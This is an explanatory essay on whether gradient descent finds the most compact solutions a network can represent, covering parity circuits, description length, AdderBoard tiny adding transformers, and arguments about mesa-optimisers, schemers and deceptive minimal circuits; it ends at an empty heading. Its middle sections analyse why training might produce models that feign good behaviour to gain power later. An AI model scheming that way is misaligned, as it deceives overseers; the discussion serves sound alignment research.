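# Whether gradient descent can reach the most compact solutions a neural network could hold

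## What compactness means and how training searches for a solution

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its input is a list of numbers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and passes them through a simple nonlinear function (a common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero), and the last layer gives the output. The architecture, meaning how many layers there are and what connects to what, normally stays fixed, so what the network computes depends on the weights, which training sets. A network big enough for a task can usually do it in many ways, some far more compact than others, but the existence of a compact solution doesn't determine how often training finds one.

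Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe a deep learning system by its architecture, its data, its objective and its learning rule. The objective is usually a loss, a single number for how badly the network's outputs miss the right answers on the training data. The learning rule is some form of gradient descent. The weights start at random values, a computer works out the slope of the loss with respect to every weight (the gradient), and each weight moves a little way downhill:

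$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $L$ for the loss, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. For example, suppose a network has one weight $w$ and outputs $w$ times its input, and its only training example says that the input 2 should give 6. The squared-error loss is $(2w-6)^2$. If $w$ starts at 1, the loss is 16 and the slope is −16, so with a learning rate of 0.05 the first step moves $w$ to 1.8 and the loss falls to 5.76. Further steps bring $w$ closer to 3.

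With a million weights the rule is the same, but the loss is no longer shaped like a single bowl. *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network* (2025) says people use gradient descent because there is no clear way to minimise such a loss directly, so they start from random weights and move downhill. In practice they mostly use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples at each step. Either way, each step depends only on the slope near the current weights, so training reaches a much better setting far away only if the slopes happen to lead there.

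Modern networks are also overparameterised, meaning they have more weights than the task or the training data requires, so a huge number of weight settings fit the data perfectly. According to a theorem in *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025), for almost any dataset, a smooth network with $D$ weights and $q$ outputs, trained on $N$ examples, has either no zero-loss settings or a whole surface of them with $D - qN$ dimensions. With 10,000 weights, one output and 1,000 examples, that surface has 9,000 dimensions. The loss is zero everywhere on it, so the loss alone gives no basis for choosing one point over another.

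### One function, very different sizes

Parity is the function that outputs 1 if a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. One way to implement parity on 8-bit strings is a table with an entry for each of the 256 possible strings. Another is a chain of XOR gates, each of which takes two bits and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The first gate takes the first two bits, and each later gate takes the previous gate's output and the next bit, so 8 bits need seven gates. The table and the chain give the same output for every input, but the table grows much faster as the strings get longer. At 30 bits, the table has over a billion entries and the chain has 29 gates.

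Computing the parity of 8 bits takes seven gates if XOR is available as a single gate. Carmosino, Dang and Jackman (2025), in *Simple Circuit Extensions for XOR in PTIME*, work with AND, OR and NOT gates instead. If NOT gates are not counted, one XOR takes three gates, and the parity of $n$ bits takes exactly $3(n-1)$, which is 21 for 8 bits. Schnorr had already proved that no smaller circuit exists, and Carmosino and colleagues show that every smallest circuit is a tree of $n-1$ blocks, each computing XOR or its negation. Of the six kinds of function they list with proven lower bounds, parity is the only one whose bound matches the size of the best known circuit.

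Most functions have no small circuit. Shannon showed in 1949, by a counting argument, that almost every function of $n$ bits needs on the order of $2^n/n$ gates, which is not much smaller than a lookup table. There are $2^{256}$ functions of 8 bits, far more than there are small circuits. Parity is compact because it has structure that almost all functions lack.

### What to count

How compact a setting of the weights is depends on what one counts. Six measures matter here.

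- Parameter count is the number of weights, or sometimes only the number that are not zero.
- Description length is the number of bits needed to write the model down in some agreed code, usually added to the bits needed to write down the data once the model is available.
- Circuit size is the number of elementary logic gates needed to compute the function. Finding the minimum for a given function is itself a hard computational problem.
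- Rank applies to a matrix of weights and counts its independent rows. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of rank 5 is the product of two thin matrices with 10,000 numbers between them, instead of a million.
- The norm is the overall size of the weights, typically the square root of the sum of their squares. Weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero during training, pushes it down.
- The learning coefficient measures how fast the volume of nearly optimal weights shrinks as the error tolerance shrinks. A smaller value means a simpler model.

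Parameter count and description length can disagree badly. In *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, Boué (2019) fits any dataset with a single parameter. One demonstration takes 50 random numbers, rounds each to 8 bits, and writes the resulting 400 bits end to end as the binary digits of one number between 0 and 1. A fixed formula reads them back by doubling the number eight times and dropping the whole part, which brings the next sample to the front. This model has only one parameter, but its description length is 400 bits, the same as the rounded data, so it has compressed nothing. Boué also shows that it cannot predict values it did not store. The parity table could be stored the same way, as one weight with 256 binary digits, but that weight would not help with strings of nine bits.

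Ordinary ReLU networks can also memorise many points with few weights. In *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021) proved that such a network can memorise $N$ labelled points with roughly $\sqrt{N}$ weights, as long as the points are not too close together. Each weight then needs roughly $\sqrt{N}$ bits, which they proved is unavoidable. Leaving out logarithmic factors, a million points would take about a thousand weights of about a thousand bits each, so the total is again about a million bits.

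Counting neurons has a similar problem. Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues (2020), in *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks*, found that known constructions which memorise data with very few neurons have much larger weights than necessary, so they are compact by neuron count but not by weight norm. A matrix can also have a short description and a high rank. For example, the 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with 1s down the diagonal and 0s elsewhere has the highest possible rank, though that short phrase describes it completely.

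A network with many weights can also have a short description. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, points out that large trained models often compress to small files. Different measures of compactness do sometimes agree. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, estimated learning coefficients for Pythia language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and compared them with how much the models could be compressed before the loss rose by a set amount. Models with larger coefficients tended to be less compressible. When the models were compressed by storing each weight in fewer bits, the relationship was nearly linear over much of training. Still, unless a measure is specified, "compact solution" means little more than "a setting of the weights that does the task with little machinery".

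### The shortest program

The most general measure of compactness is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object or computes a function. A very short program can print a million alternating 0s and 1s, but the results of a million coin flips almost certainly have no program much shorter than the list itself.

The length depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. A program written in language A can run in language B with an interpreter for A in front of it, and the interpreter's length doesn't depend on the program. This overhead hardly matters for large objects, but it can dominate the length for small ones. For example, a language with a built-in parity instruction expresses parity in one symbol, while another might need a few dozen. So Kolmogorov complexity is little help in deciding which of two tiny algorithms is simpler regardless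 of language.

No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. Running all programs from the shortest upwards until one prints the right string doesn't work, because some programs run forever and no general procedure can identify which. Every other method fails too, by a short proof. If a program a million bits long could compute the Kolmogorov complexity of any string, a second program could use it to check all strings in order of length and print the first with a complexity above two million bits. Such a string exists because there are only finitely many programs of two million bits or fewer. The second program would need the million bits of the first plus a little extra for the loop, so it would be barely over a million bits long. But it would print a string that no program of two million bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction.

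It is easy to find an upper bound on the length of a network's shortest description, because any compressed file, together with the program that unpacks it, is a description of its contents. Wilson uses a model's file size in this way. But a small file doesn't prove that no smaller one exists, so we can often show that a trained network can be compressed to a given size, but hardly ever that it is as compact as possible. Establishing an optimum, such as the 21 gates for parity, requires a narrower measure of compactness and a special proof.

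### Existence, preference and arrival

An argument that training will produce a compact algorithm has to get three separate things right:

1. Does a compact solution exist in the architecture?
2. Does the training objective prefer it, in the sense of giving it a better score than its rivals?
3. Does gradient descent arrive at it?

A hand-built solution, with weights set by a person or a compiler, is enough to prove that a solution exists. Plain loss is equal for all perfect fits, so any preference among them must come from a term added to the objective, such as weight decay, or from the path that training takes. Arrival means that the solution is reachable, meaning that gradient-based training finds it from an ordinary random start, in a feasible number of steps and with non-negligible probability.

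In easy cases, gradient descent reaches the solution that the objective favors. Wilson fits data with a high-order polynomial and adds a penalty that grows steeply with the order of each term. If the points lie on a straight line, many settings of the coefficients fit them perfectly, but the straight line has the lowest penalty. This is a simplicity bias, a tendency to select simpler functions among those that fit equally well. With squared error and a squared penalty, the objective is shaped like a single bowl, so gradient descent with a sensible step size reaches the bottom. A neural network's objective generally doesn't have this shape.

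Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, ran an experiment on parity that separates the questions. They used a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and an objective that adds the number of bits needed to describe the weights to the number needed to describe the answers. They built a solution by hand using ALTA, a compiler that turns symbolic programs into transformer weights, then compared training from those weights with training from random ones.

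| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the weights | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on the out-of-distribution length test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary loss | not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | about 2,800,000 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Hand-built | Description length | about 870 | 100% | 100% |

The compact solution exists, and its score on the objective is better by a factor of about three thousand. Training from a random start still reached a different solution, which did not generalize reliably to new lengths on a task where guessing is right half the time. Shaw and colleagues looked for the cause in a smaller network whose only task was to copy its input. Their code is shorter when the weights cluster tightly around a few values, but during training the clusters collapsed into one broad cluster. This particular objective may therefore be partly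 responsible for the failure. The failed runs show that training can miss a solution even when it scores much better, but they do not prove that every training method would miss it.

Whether a compact solution also does well on new data is a separate question. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, object to explanations of deep learning that call a low norm or a short description "simplicity" and then treat good predictions as the natural result. Classical theorems link a small class of models to reliable prediction. They argue that no theorem makes this link for properties of an individual model, and that the word "simplicity" hides its absence. Wilson is more optimistic and cites bounds under which a model that fits well and compresses well must also predict well. But those bounds hold for any code chosen before seeing the data, and they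 are useful only if the models that fit are short in that code. This depends on the task and the training, and the bounds don't guarantee it.

### Simple function, messy mechanism

A network can compute a simple function in a complicated way, as the parity table does. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives a visual example. Its networks take the coordinates of a pixel and output its colour, so each network draws a single picture, and the output of each neuron inside it also forms a picture. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones would have offspring. Kumar and colleagues rewrote it as a standard layered network, then used SGD to train the same architecture from random weights to draw the same skull.

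The two pictures look identical, but the networks produce them differently. The bred network builds its skull from 24 distinct patterns. Left-right symmetry appears early, and both halves share the same computation. The trained network uses many more patterns and shows no symmetry until the output layer. Changing a single weight in the bred network can open or close the mouth, for example, while in the trained network it just garbles the image. The team also checked whether the trained network had the same tidy structure spread across neurons, but didn't find it with other ways of breaking down the activity.

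A compact solution certainly exists here, since both networks have the same architecture. The loss only measured how well the picture matched, so it gave the compact solution no advantage. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) changed the objective. They trained networks to draw a Picbreeder butterfly while a second network compressed their internal activity, and added a penalty for activity that compressed badly. The output was nearly the same as without the penalty, but the internal patterns followed the butterfly's symmetry much better. For the pictures, the evidence in both papers rests mostly on visual inspection of a few networks, not on a count of bits or gates. Sheppard and colleagues also tried their penalty on a transformer learning division modulo 97, arithmetic that wraps round at 97. With the fastest version of the penalty added to weight decay, the median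 run reached 99% accuracy on problems held out of training in about a twelfth of the steps that weight decay alone needed. This result measures how quickly the network learned to generalise, not how compact its solution was.

Ordinary training can also produce compact internal activity. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on sequences generated by five independent hidden processes. A network could track every combination of the processes' states, which takes 242 dimensions of internal activity, or track each process separately, which takes 10. The trained networks ended up using about 10, even without weight decay and even when they were large enough to use all 242. However, the data came from cleanly separable parts, and real data may not. The dimension count also measures only activity, and a network could use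 far more weights than it needs to produce ten-dimensional activity.

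## Arguments that assume training finds compact algorithms

Some people make predictions about advanced AI systems by identifying the simplest or shortest algorithm for a task and concluding that training will produce it. Such arguments have led people to expect trained networks that do their own internal planning or deceive their developers. These arguments all depend on gradient descent finding the compact algorithm, though their proponents often don't state that premise.

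### Search as a compressed policy

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, ask when training would produce a network that is itself an optimiser. They define an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A chess program that looks ahead and compares positions is an optimiser in this sense, but a bottle cap isn't, even though its designer optimised it to keep water in. They call a trained network that runs such a search a mesa-optimiser, and they worry that its internal objective could differ from the one its developers trained it on.

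One of their arguments is about compression:

1. Some tasks require a very complicated policy, meaning a rule for what to do in each situation.
2. A general search procedure is a much shorter description of such a policy than a list of its actions.
3. Training favours policies with short descriptions, and gradient descent can get to them. *(needs reachability)*
4. So training on such tasks tends to produce a mesa-optimiser.

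One such argument uses the example of a single long maze. If the route passes 100,000 forks with two branches each, writing down every turn takes 100,000 bits. A breadth-first search, which explores outwards from the start until it reaches the exit, works on any maze and fits in perhaps ten lines of code, or about 3,000 bits. A training process that selected for short descriptions might therefore produce a network that can solve every maze, even if the network trained on only one. But if all the walls connect to the outer wall, keeping one hand on the wall also leads to the exit. That rule is even shorter than the search and doesn't involve comparing plans.

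Hubinger and colleagues also give a toy model. Suppose training can apply $P$ bits of optimisation in total, and the environment has $N$ instances that each need a different policy. Building a search procedure worth $x$ bits on every instance costs $f(x)$, and training divides the rest of the budget among the instances as ready-made rules. They assume that training then settles on

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[ \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x \right]$$

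For example, let $P$ be 1,000 and $f(x)$ be $x^2$. With 10 instances, the best choice is $x = 5$, which gives 102.5 bits per instance, barely more than the 100 available without search. With 100 instances, the best choice is to spend the whole budget on search, which gives about 32 bits per instance instead of 10. So diverse environments favour search if training finds the best split. The model assumes that training finds this split, so it can't be evidence that training does.

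The paper treats reachability as a separate condition. Nearly all training methods are local, so a mesa-optimiser has to lie at the end of a path along which performance improves more or less steadily. Training might never find an excellent algorithm if the algorithms around it are bad. Hubinger and colleagues suspect this could be a real obstacle to learning search, because much of a search procedure may have to be in place before any of it helps. For example, the ability to list routes through a maze doesn't help a network solve it if the network can't recognise the exit.

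They don't settle how often training would get past this, and they list other factors that should help or hurt. Bigger models should help because they can represent more algorithms, and so should the simplicity bias that almost any training method has. A penalty on running time should hurt, because search is slow to run. They also note that evolution had to specify the brain indirectly, through DNA, which put pressure on the brain's design to be compressible. Gradient descent sets every weight directly, so it lacks that pressure.

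*Inner search processes are not compute efficient* gives more weight to running time. Where a domain has regularities to exploit, learned shortcuts take less compute to run than a search. Simplicity might still decide which of the two training finds in domains with few shortcuts, such as randomised mazes.

### The simplicity argument for scheming

If training does produce a goal-directed model, it could end up with many different goals. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examines the possibility of a schemer, a model that performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. For a goal-directed model somewhat above human level that understands its own situation, trained with the standard methods of the time, Carlsmith's rough estimate is a 25% chance of scheming. One of the arguments in the report goes like this:

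1. A very wide range of long-term goals would give a capable model a reason to score well in training, so a schemer's goal can be very simple.
2. A model that scores well without scheming needs a more specific goal, which is probably more complex.
3. Among models that score equally well, training arrives at the simpler ones, and does so strongly enough for a difference in goals to matter. *(needs reachability)*
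4. So training tends to produce schemers.

Carlsmith finds discussions of this argument vague about what "simple" means. It could mean that the network's algorithm would be short if someone rewrote it in a language like Python, which Carlsmith calls re-writing simplicity. This is close to Kolmogorov complexity and depends on the choice of language in the same way. Parameter simplicity means that the network uses few parameters to encode the algorithm. People also sometimes call a hypothesis simple just because it was likely to begin with. Carlsmith calls this trivial simplicity, because it makes "training favours simple models" true by definition.

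Carlsmith's most compelling reason to expect training to select for simplicity is that an algorithm that uses fewer parameters leaves more of them for other work, which should raise the network's score. This supports re-writing simplicity, which is about short code, only to the extent that algorithms with shorter code also use fewer parameters. The argument also seems weak for a heavily overparameterised network, which may gain very little from freeing up weights it doesn't need. Carlsmith also mentions a second possible reason: evidence that networks with randomly chosen weights tend to compute simple functions, which would mean the bias exists before training starts.

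The advantage of a schemer's simpler goal looks small. Carlsmith supposes that a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes up at most about a million parameters, so a schemer whose goal needed only one parameter would free roughly a millionth of the model's capacity.

Even this overstates the saving, because a schemer has to understand honesty and reward anyway to play along in training. A simpler goal can save parameters only in specifying which of the model's existing concepts motivates it. A 50-bit label can pick out any one of $2^{50}$ concepts, so at one parameter per bit, the simpler goal saves at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. A schemer also needs machinery for working out when to cooperate and when to defect, which could easily take more parameters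 than that.

However, whether a difference of 50 parameters is negligible depends on how training selects among solutions. If simplicity matters only because it frees up capacity, the difference is surely negligible. But if training behaved like a random draw in which each extra bit halves a solution's odds, a difference of 50 bits would change the odds by a factor of $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$.

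Carlsmith also points out an odd consequence of assuming that training selects very hard for simple goals and that the path it takes doesn't matter. A model trained only to collect gold coins could end up with the goal of maximising hydrogen, if that were the simplest long-term goal available. Carlsmith is sceptical of this, partly because he doubts that the path can be ignored. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Hubinger says that the biases of machine learning are poorly understood, so he separately analyses the case where the outcome depends heavily on the path of training and the case where it doesn't. The simplicity argument fits the second case best.

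*You Are What You Eat* (2025) makes a related argument that a bias towards simple solutions can produce misaligned models even when aligned behaviour is the unique optimum for the training data. Human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, and training may settle on a cruder pattern that fits most of the data. This argument assumes that the crude pattern is easy to reach and the exact one is hard, but not that training finds the most compact perfect solution.

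### Counting schemers

Carlsmith's report also discusses a counting argument, which doesn't mention simplicity at all:

1. Among the models that score well in training, many more are schemers than non-schemers.
2. Training is about as likely to arrive at any one of these models as at any other. *(needs reachability)*
3. So training will probably produce a schemer.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody of the counting argument. Of the functions that fit the training data, many more fail on everything else than generalise, so by the same reasoning neural networks should never generalise. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. With 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, about $10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ functions get all the examples right. The trained network passed the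 test, although practically all of these functions fail it.

A network can also represent solutions that fit the training data but fail on new data. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks this way. They got networks with near-perfect training accuracy but test accuracy below 53%, on a task where guessing gives 50%. Many of these had weights close to those of a normally trained network that scored 98.5%.

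Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that one should give every possibility the same probability without a reason to favour some. The resulting probabilities depend on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, in which the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle depends on the process that generates the chord. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord perpendicular to the radius there, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random within the circle.

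Several people replying to Belrose and Pope think the parody should count settings of a network's weights rather than functions, because gradient descent moves through weights and a simple function can correspond to far more settings than a complicated one. As a rough analogy, suppose that in a computer file of 1,000 bits, a general rule for addition takes up 100 bits and a table of memorised sums takes up 600. The leftover bits can be anything, so $2^{900}$ files contain the rule and only $2^{400}$ contain that particular table. Counting files therefore favours the general rule, which makes the argument from counting much the same as the argument from simplicity. On this view the parody fails, because counting weight settings correctly would lead us to expect networks to generalise.

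That saves the form of the argument, but it doesn't show that more weight settings implement schemers than non-schemers, and nobody knows how to count them. Belrose and Pope also object to replacing the count with description length. If the language gives short codes to whatever is likely, "simple" just means "likely", and intuitions about which goals sound simple don't show which goals are likely. Belrose would be "shocked" if the simplicity bias of neural networks had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity.

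One commenter on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* argues that friendly goals take up a tiny share of almost any reasonable space of possibilities, so the exact choice of space hardly matters. The post's author replies with an example from biology. Hardly any of the DNA sequences that would build something as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but it isn't hard to set up a selection process that repeatedly produces legs. The author still grants that counting should shift one's beliefs a little, though less so the further the count is from how training works. That seems about right, because a count of possible outcomes is a starting guess that almost any knowledge of the training process should outweigh.

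### The smallest circuit

Christiano and Hubinger discussed a cleaner version of the problem, which replaces the trained network with the smallest circuit that does the task. Christiano (2018), in *Open question*, asks whether that circuit could be a "daemon", a goal-directed system that does the task only because doing so serves some goal of its own. Christiano's guess is that it couldn't:

1. A daemon spends some of its gates on working out whether to do the task well.
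2. A circuit that skips this and simply does the task well is smaller.
3. So the smallest circuit is not a daemon.

Circuit size differs from program length. A circuit has no loops, so repeating a step a million times takes a million copies of its gates, while a program needs only one copy of the step and an instruction to repeat it. A small circuit can therefore do only a little computation, whereas a short program can run for any length of time. Christiano was already convinced that daemons are a problem when selecting for short programs, and wanted to know whether selecting for little computation would avoid them.

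The second step is hard to prove. Someone could scramble a daemon so thoroughly that no efficient procedure can find and remove the superfluous part, which rules out the obvious kind of proof. Hubinger and colleagues nevertheless propose a stronger version, as a speculative conjecture, that no circuit of minimal size or depth can be a mesa-optimiser.

Later that year, Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, argued that the smallest circuit could be dangerous after all. Hubinger supposes that the smallest circuit for a family of tasks, such as "classify this image, given these training examples", first learns a policy and then runs it, and that the learned policy is deceptive on at least one of the tasks. Hubinger then shows how to merge the family into one large task whose smallest circuit contains the same learning procedure, and so sometimes runs the deceptive policy. The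 fastest search for a policy may find one that isn't the fastest to run, so whatever makes the smallest circuit safe need not carry over to the policy it learns.

A commenter asked why the smallest circuit would learn anything, when it could have the right policies built in. Hubinger replied that a table of answers grows with every problem added, so with enough problems a learning procedure is smaller than the table. Another commenter noticed that the proof doesn't use any property of deception. It would work equally well for any other property that the smallest circuit for a family of tasks might show on one of them. The result therefore depends entirely on the two suppositions, neither of which is proved.

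To reach a conclusion about trained networks, Christiano's argument would need another premise:

4. Training produces the smallest circuit, or one close enough to share its properties. *(needs reachability)*

Christiano doesn't claim this, and says that the question has little importance in itself because realistic training has a strong bias towards simplicity. The argument rules out superfluous gates because a circuit that has them isn't the smallest, so it doesn't apply to a circuit with even a few gates more than the minimum. A network that stores parity as a table, for example, has none of the tree structure that all the smallest parity circuits share. If the smallest circuit for some task has a billion gates, a network that uses 1% more has ten million extra gates, which might be plenty for a daemon. Hubinger's counterexample doesn't cover larger networks either, since they needn't be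 deceptive just because the smallest circuit for the same task is.

### Deep learning as program synthesis

A much broader hypothesis, which is common among researchers at the leading AI labs, is that deep learning works because it is a tractable form of program synthesis. Program synthesis is a search through possible programs for one that explains the data. The theoretical ideal is Solomonoff induction, which considers every program that fits the data and gives more weight to the shorter ones. The hypothesis is that gradient descent ends up somewhere similar by completely different means:

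1. Real data have structure that fairly short programs can capture.
2. Neural networks can represent such programs, since a network of reasonable size can imitate any reasonably small circuit.
3. Gradient descent finds short programs that fit the data. *(needs reachability)*
4. So trained networks contain short programs built from simple parts, which is why they generalise.

There is some direct evidence that trained networks contain compact programs, where "program" means the mechanism inside the network, not the function it computes. In the image classifier InceptionV1, a neuron that responds to cars takes its input from neurons that respond to wheels, windows and car bodies. Small networks trained on modular addition sometimes memorise the examples first and much later switch to a compact general algorithm, a change researchers call grokking. But few networks are this easy to understand.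 The others look messy, perhaps because they contain no compact program or because people are looking for it in the wrong way.

The third premise raises what proponents call the search problem. Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, and even its practical approximations take exponential time. There are about $10^{30}$ programs of 100 bits, so checking a billion per second would take around 40 trillion years, and each extra bit doubles the time. Gradient descent gets results in weeks using only the slope at its current position, and the loss doesn't measure program length. Something about how weights encode programs must make the short ones reachable by small local improvements.

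One clue is that the loss is simple when one looks at outputs instead of weights. Let $g_0$ be the network's current outputs on the training data, $g_1$ the correct outputs and $\ell$ the squared error. Then for any $t$ between 0 and 1,

$$\ell\big((1-t)\,g_0 + t\,g_1\big) = (1-t)^2\, \ell(g_0)$$

If the outputs could move in a straight line towards the correct answers, the loss would fall all the way. But training can only change the weights, and there may be no way to change them that moves the outputs along that line. Whether there is depends on the map from weights to functions, so proponents think the answer to the search problem lies in this map.

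They conjecture that programs with shared structure lie close together in this map, with direct downhill paths between them, and that simpler programs lie on the way to more complicated ones. If so, gradient descent could build a program piece by piece without searching through all the alternatives. This would also help with the worry about mesa-optimisers, where half a search procedure might be no use, because the question would become whether each part improves the loss when it is added.

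The conjecture currently lacks most of what a proof would need. Nobody has precisely defined which program a given setting of the weights implements. Weights can change continuously from one program to another, with no obvious point where one ends and the other begins. Nobody has defined "adjacent" programs either. Even with both definitions, someone would have to show that the downhill paths exist, that gradient descent follows them from a random start, and that it doesn't take too long. A nearby downhill path isn't enough, because gradient descent takes the steepest direction, which could lead elsewhere. The result also can't hold for every short program, since training from random weights did not find Shaw and colleagues' hand-built parity solution.

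### If training is only moderately compact

If gradient descent reliably gets within a factor of ten of the shortest description but no closer, the compression argument for mesa-optimisers keeps some of its force. In the maze, ten times the length of a breadth-first search is about 30,000 bits, far fewer than the 100,000 needed to list the turns, so training would have to find something shorter than the list. But 30,000 bits are also enough to encode many kinds of rules of thumb, alone or mixed with a little search. The argument would then favour compression in general much more than it favours search.

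The simplicity argument for scheming is weaker if simplicity matters only because it saves capacity. A trillion-parameter model that wastes 1% of its parameters wastes ten billion, whereas Carlsmith estimates a saving of about 50. Waste matters less if training resembles a random draw of weights, because the odds of drawing a schemer or a non-schemer may differ even if both are wasteful. The same is true of the counting argument. Neither argument needs training to find the most compact model, but both need it to sample weights in roughly the right proportions, which is also a strong assumption.

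The arguments in the minimal-circuit exchange don't apply to a network ten times larger than the minimum. Covering such a network would require a theorem about every circuit up to that size, and neither Christiano's intuition nor Hubinger's construction provides one.

If gradient descent cannot reach the most compact solutions, the program synthesis hypothesis could be kept with the fewest changes, because it can explain generalisation as long as networks find programs much shorter than a table of the training data. It would lose some predictive power, though, because many different programs are less than ten times as long as the shortest, and knowing the shortest would no longer be enough to predict which of them a trained network contains.

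## Ten-digit addition in the smallest possible transformer

Addition is a good test of whether training finds compact solutions, because people have tried hard both to write tiny adding networks by hand and to train them. Most of these networks come from AdderBoard, a public contest that Papailiopoulos, a machine-learning researcher, started in early 2026. The goal is to build the smallest transformer that adds two 10-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy.

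A transformer reads a sequence of symbols, called tokens, and represents each one as a list of numbers. In its attention step, each position takes a weighted average of information from itself and earlier positions. A small feedforward network then processes each position separately. The transformer outputs one token at a time and adds each to the input for the next step.

The contest tests each entry on 10,000 random pairs of numbers and 10 edge cases. The network must use attention and write its answer one digit at a time, and the code that runs it may not do any of the adding. Contestants can choose the input format, such as writing the numbers backwards. The contest measures compactness by the number of distinct parameters, so a weight used in several places counts once. Fixed position encodings (the numbers that mark where each token sits) don't count.

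AdderBoard has one table for hand-coded solutions and another for trained networks, whose weights must come from a learning algorithm that would also work on other tasks.

The first trained entries came from two AI coding agents that Papailiopoulos gave the same prompt. Claude Code produced a network with 6,080 parameters, and Codex produced one with 1,644. At the end of February 2026, the records were 36 parameters for hand-coded networks and 311 for trained ones, according to ks2048's Hacker News discussion *Smallest transformer that can add two 10-digit numbers* (2026). By April, the contest's tables listed records of 10 for hand-coded networks and 62 for trained ones. A trained network with 57 parameters, which appeared in March, isn't in those tables.

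Several contestants noticed that accuracy dropped sharply below about 800 parameters. But 17 of the 19 trained entries in the April table fall below that size, so the drop came from how people were training these networks at the time, not from a limit on what training can reach.

The hand-coded record fell further in October 2026, when an AI agent designed a five-parameter network in a run that took eight minutes and cost $1.05, as Ganesan (2026) reports in *Infinity Machine*. The network solved all 10,010 problems in each of three versions of the test.

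### How five parameters can add

The input to Ganesan's network is the first number, a 0, the second number and another 0, with each number's lowest digit first. Each number and its 0 take up 11 places, and the position encoding repeats every 11 tokens. The third digits of both numbers and of the answer therefore have the same encoding, which lines up the columns.

The network has two attention heads, which are attention steps that run in parallel. Head A attends to the next column and averages its two digits, and doubling the average gives their sum. Head B determines whether the previous column produced a carry. It computes $(s-o)/3$, where $s$ is the sum of that column's two input digits and $o$ is the answer digit the network wrote for it. The difference $s-o$ is 0 if the column didn't overflow and 10 if it did, or one less in either case if a carry came into the column. A steep threshold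 between the two cases turns the result into a carry $c$ of 0 or 1.

Now let $t$ be the sum of the next column's two digits. The network gives each possible answer digit $k$ the score

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi}{10}\,(t + c - k)\right)$$

and writes the digit with the highest score. The cosine repeats every ten steps, so a column total of 12 gives the digit 2 without any separate step to subtract 10.

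For example, in 27 + 85, the units add up to 12, so the network writes 2. Then $s-o$ is 12 − 2 = 10, which means a carry, and the tens add up to 2 + 8 + 1 = 11, so it writes 1. For the tens, $s-o$ is 10 − 1 = 9, which also means a carry, so the hundreds digit is 1 and the answer is 112.

The five parameters are the angle per digit, the factor of 2, the carry threshold, and two numbers that make the attention and the threshold sharp. The agent set them directly, so the design doesn't show whether training could find them.

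### Easy to write, hard to learn

The 36-parameter network from February, by a contestant called alexlitz, adds in a completely different way. *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* explains that the network writes the answer with the highest digit first and never handles carries explicitly. Its attention weights shrink by a factor of 10 from each digit to the next, so a single number inside the network can hold everything left to write. For 27 + 85, that number starts at 112. After the network writes the first 1, 12 remains, and after the second 1, 2 remains.

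An 11-digit number needs more precision than the usual 32-bit format, which keeps about seven digits, so the network uses 64-bit numbers. Its author doubts that a transformer could learn this method, because the output scores are so large that they would almost certainly make training unstable, and hardly anyone trains in 64-bit precision.

Writing the highest digit first also makes addition harder to learn. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers (2023)* trained a small transformer on sums of numbers with up to three digits. When the answers had their lowest digit first, the network learned to add perfectly from about 2,500 examples. With the highest digit first, it did poorly even with more examples. The highest digit can depend on every digit in the input, whereas a network that starts with the lowest digit only has to add one column at a time, plus any carry from the column before.

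*181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition* (Liu, February 2026) provides a more direct comparison. Liu replaced attention with a short sliding window that combines three neighbouring columns. In principle, about ten parameters should be enough, made up of three window weights in the ratio 1:10:100 and a handful of ReLU neurons. But Liu says weights of such different sizes are hard to learn, and that a ReLU neuron can "die", depending on its starting weights. A dead neuron outputs zero for every input, so it gets no gradient and training can't revive it, and a network with the bare minimum of neurons has no spare to take its place.

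The network Liu did train has 181 parameters. Its window weights came out in roughly the ratio 1:10:100, so training found a central part of the compact design, but in a network about 18 times the estimated size.

### The trained network with 57 parameters

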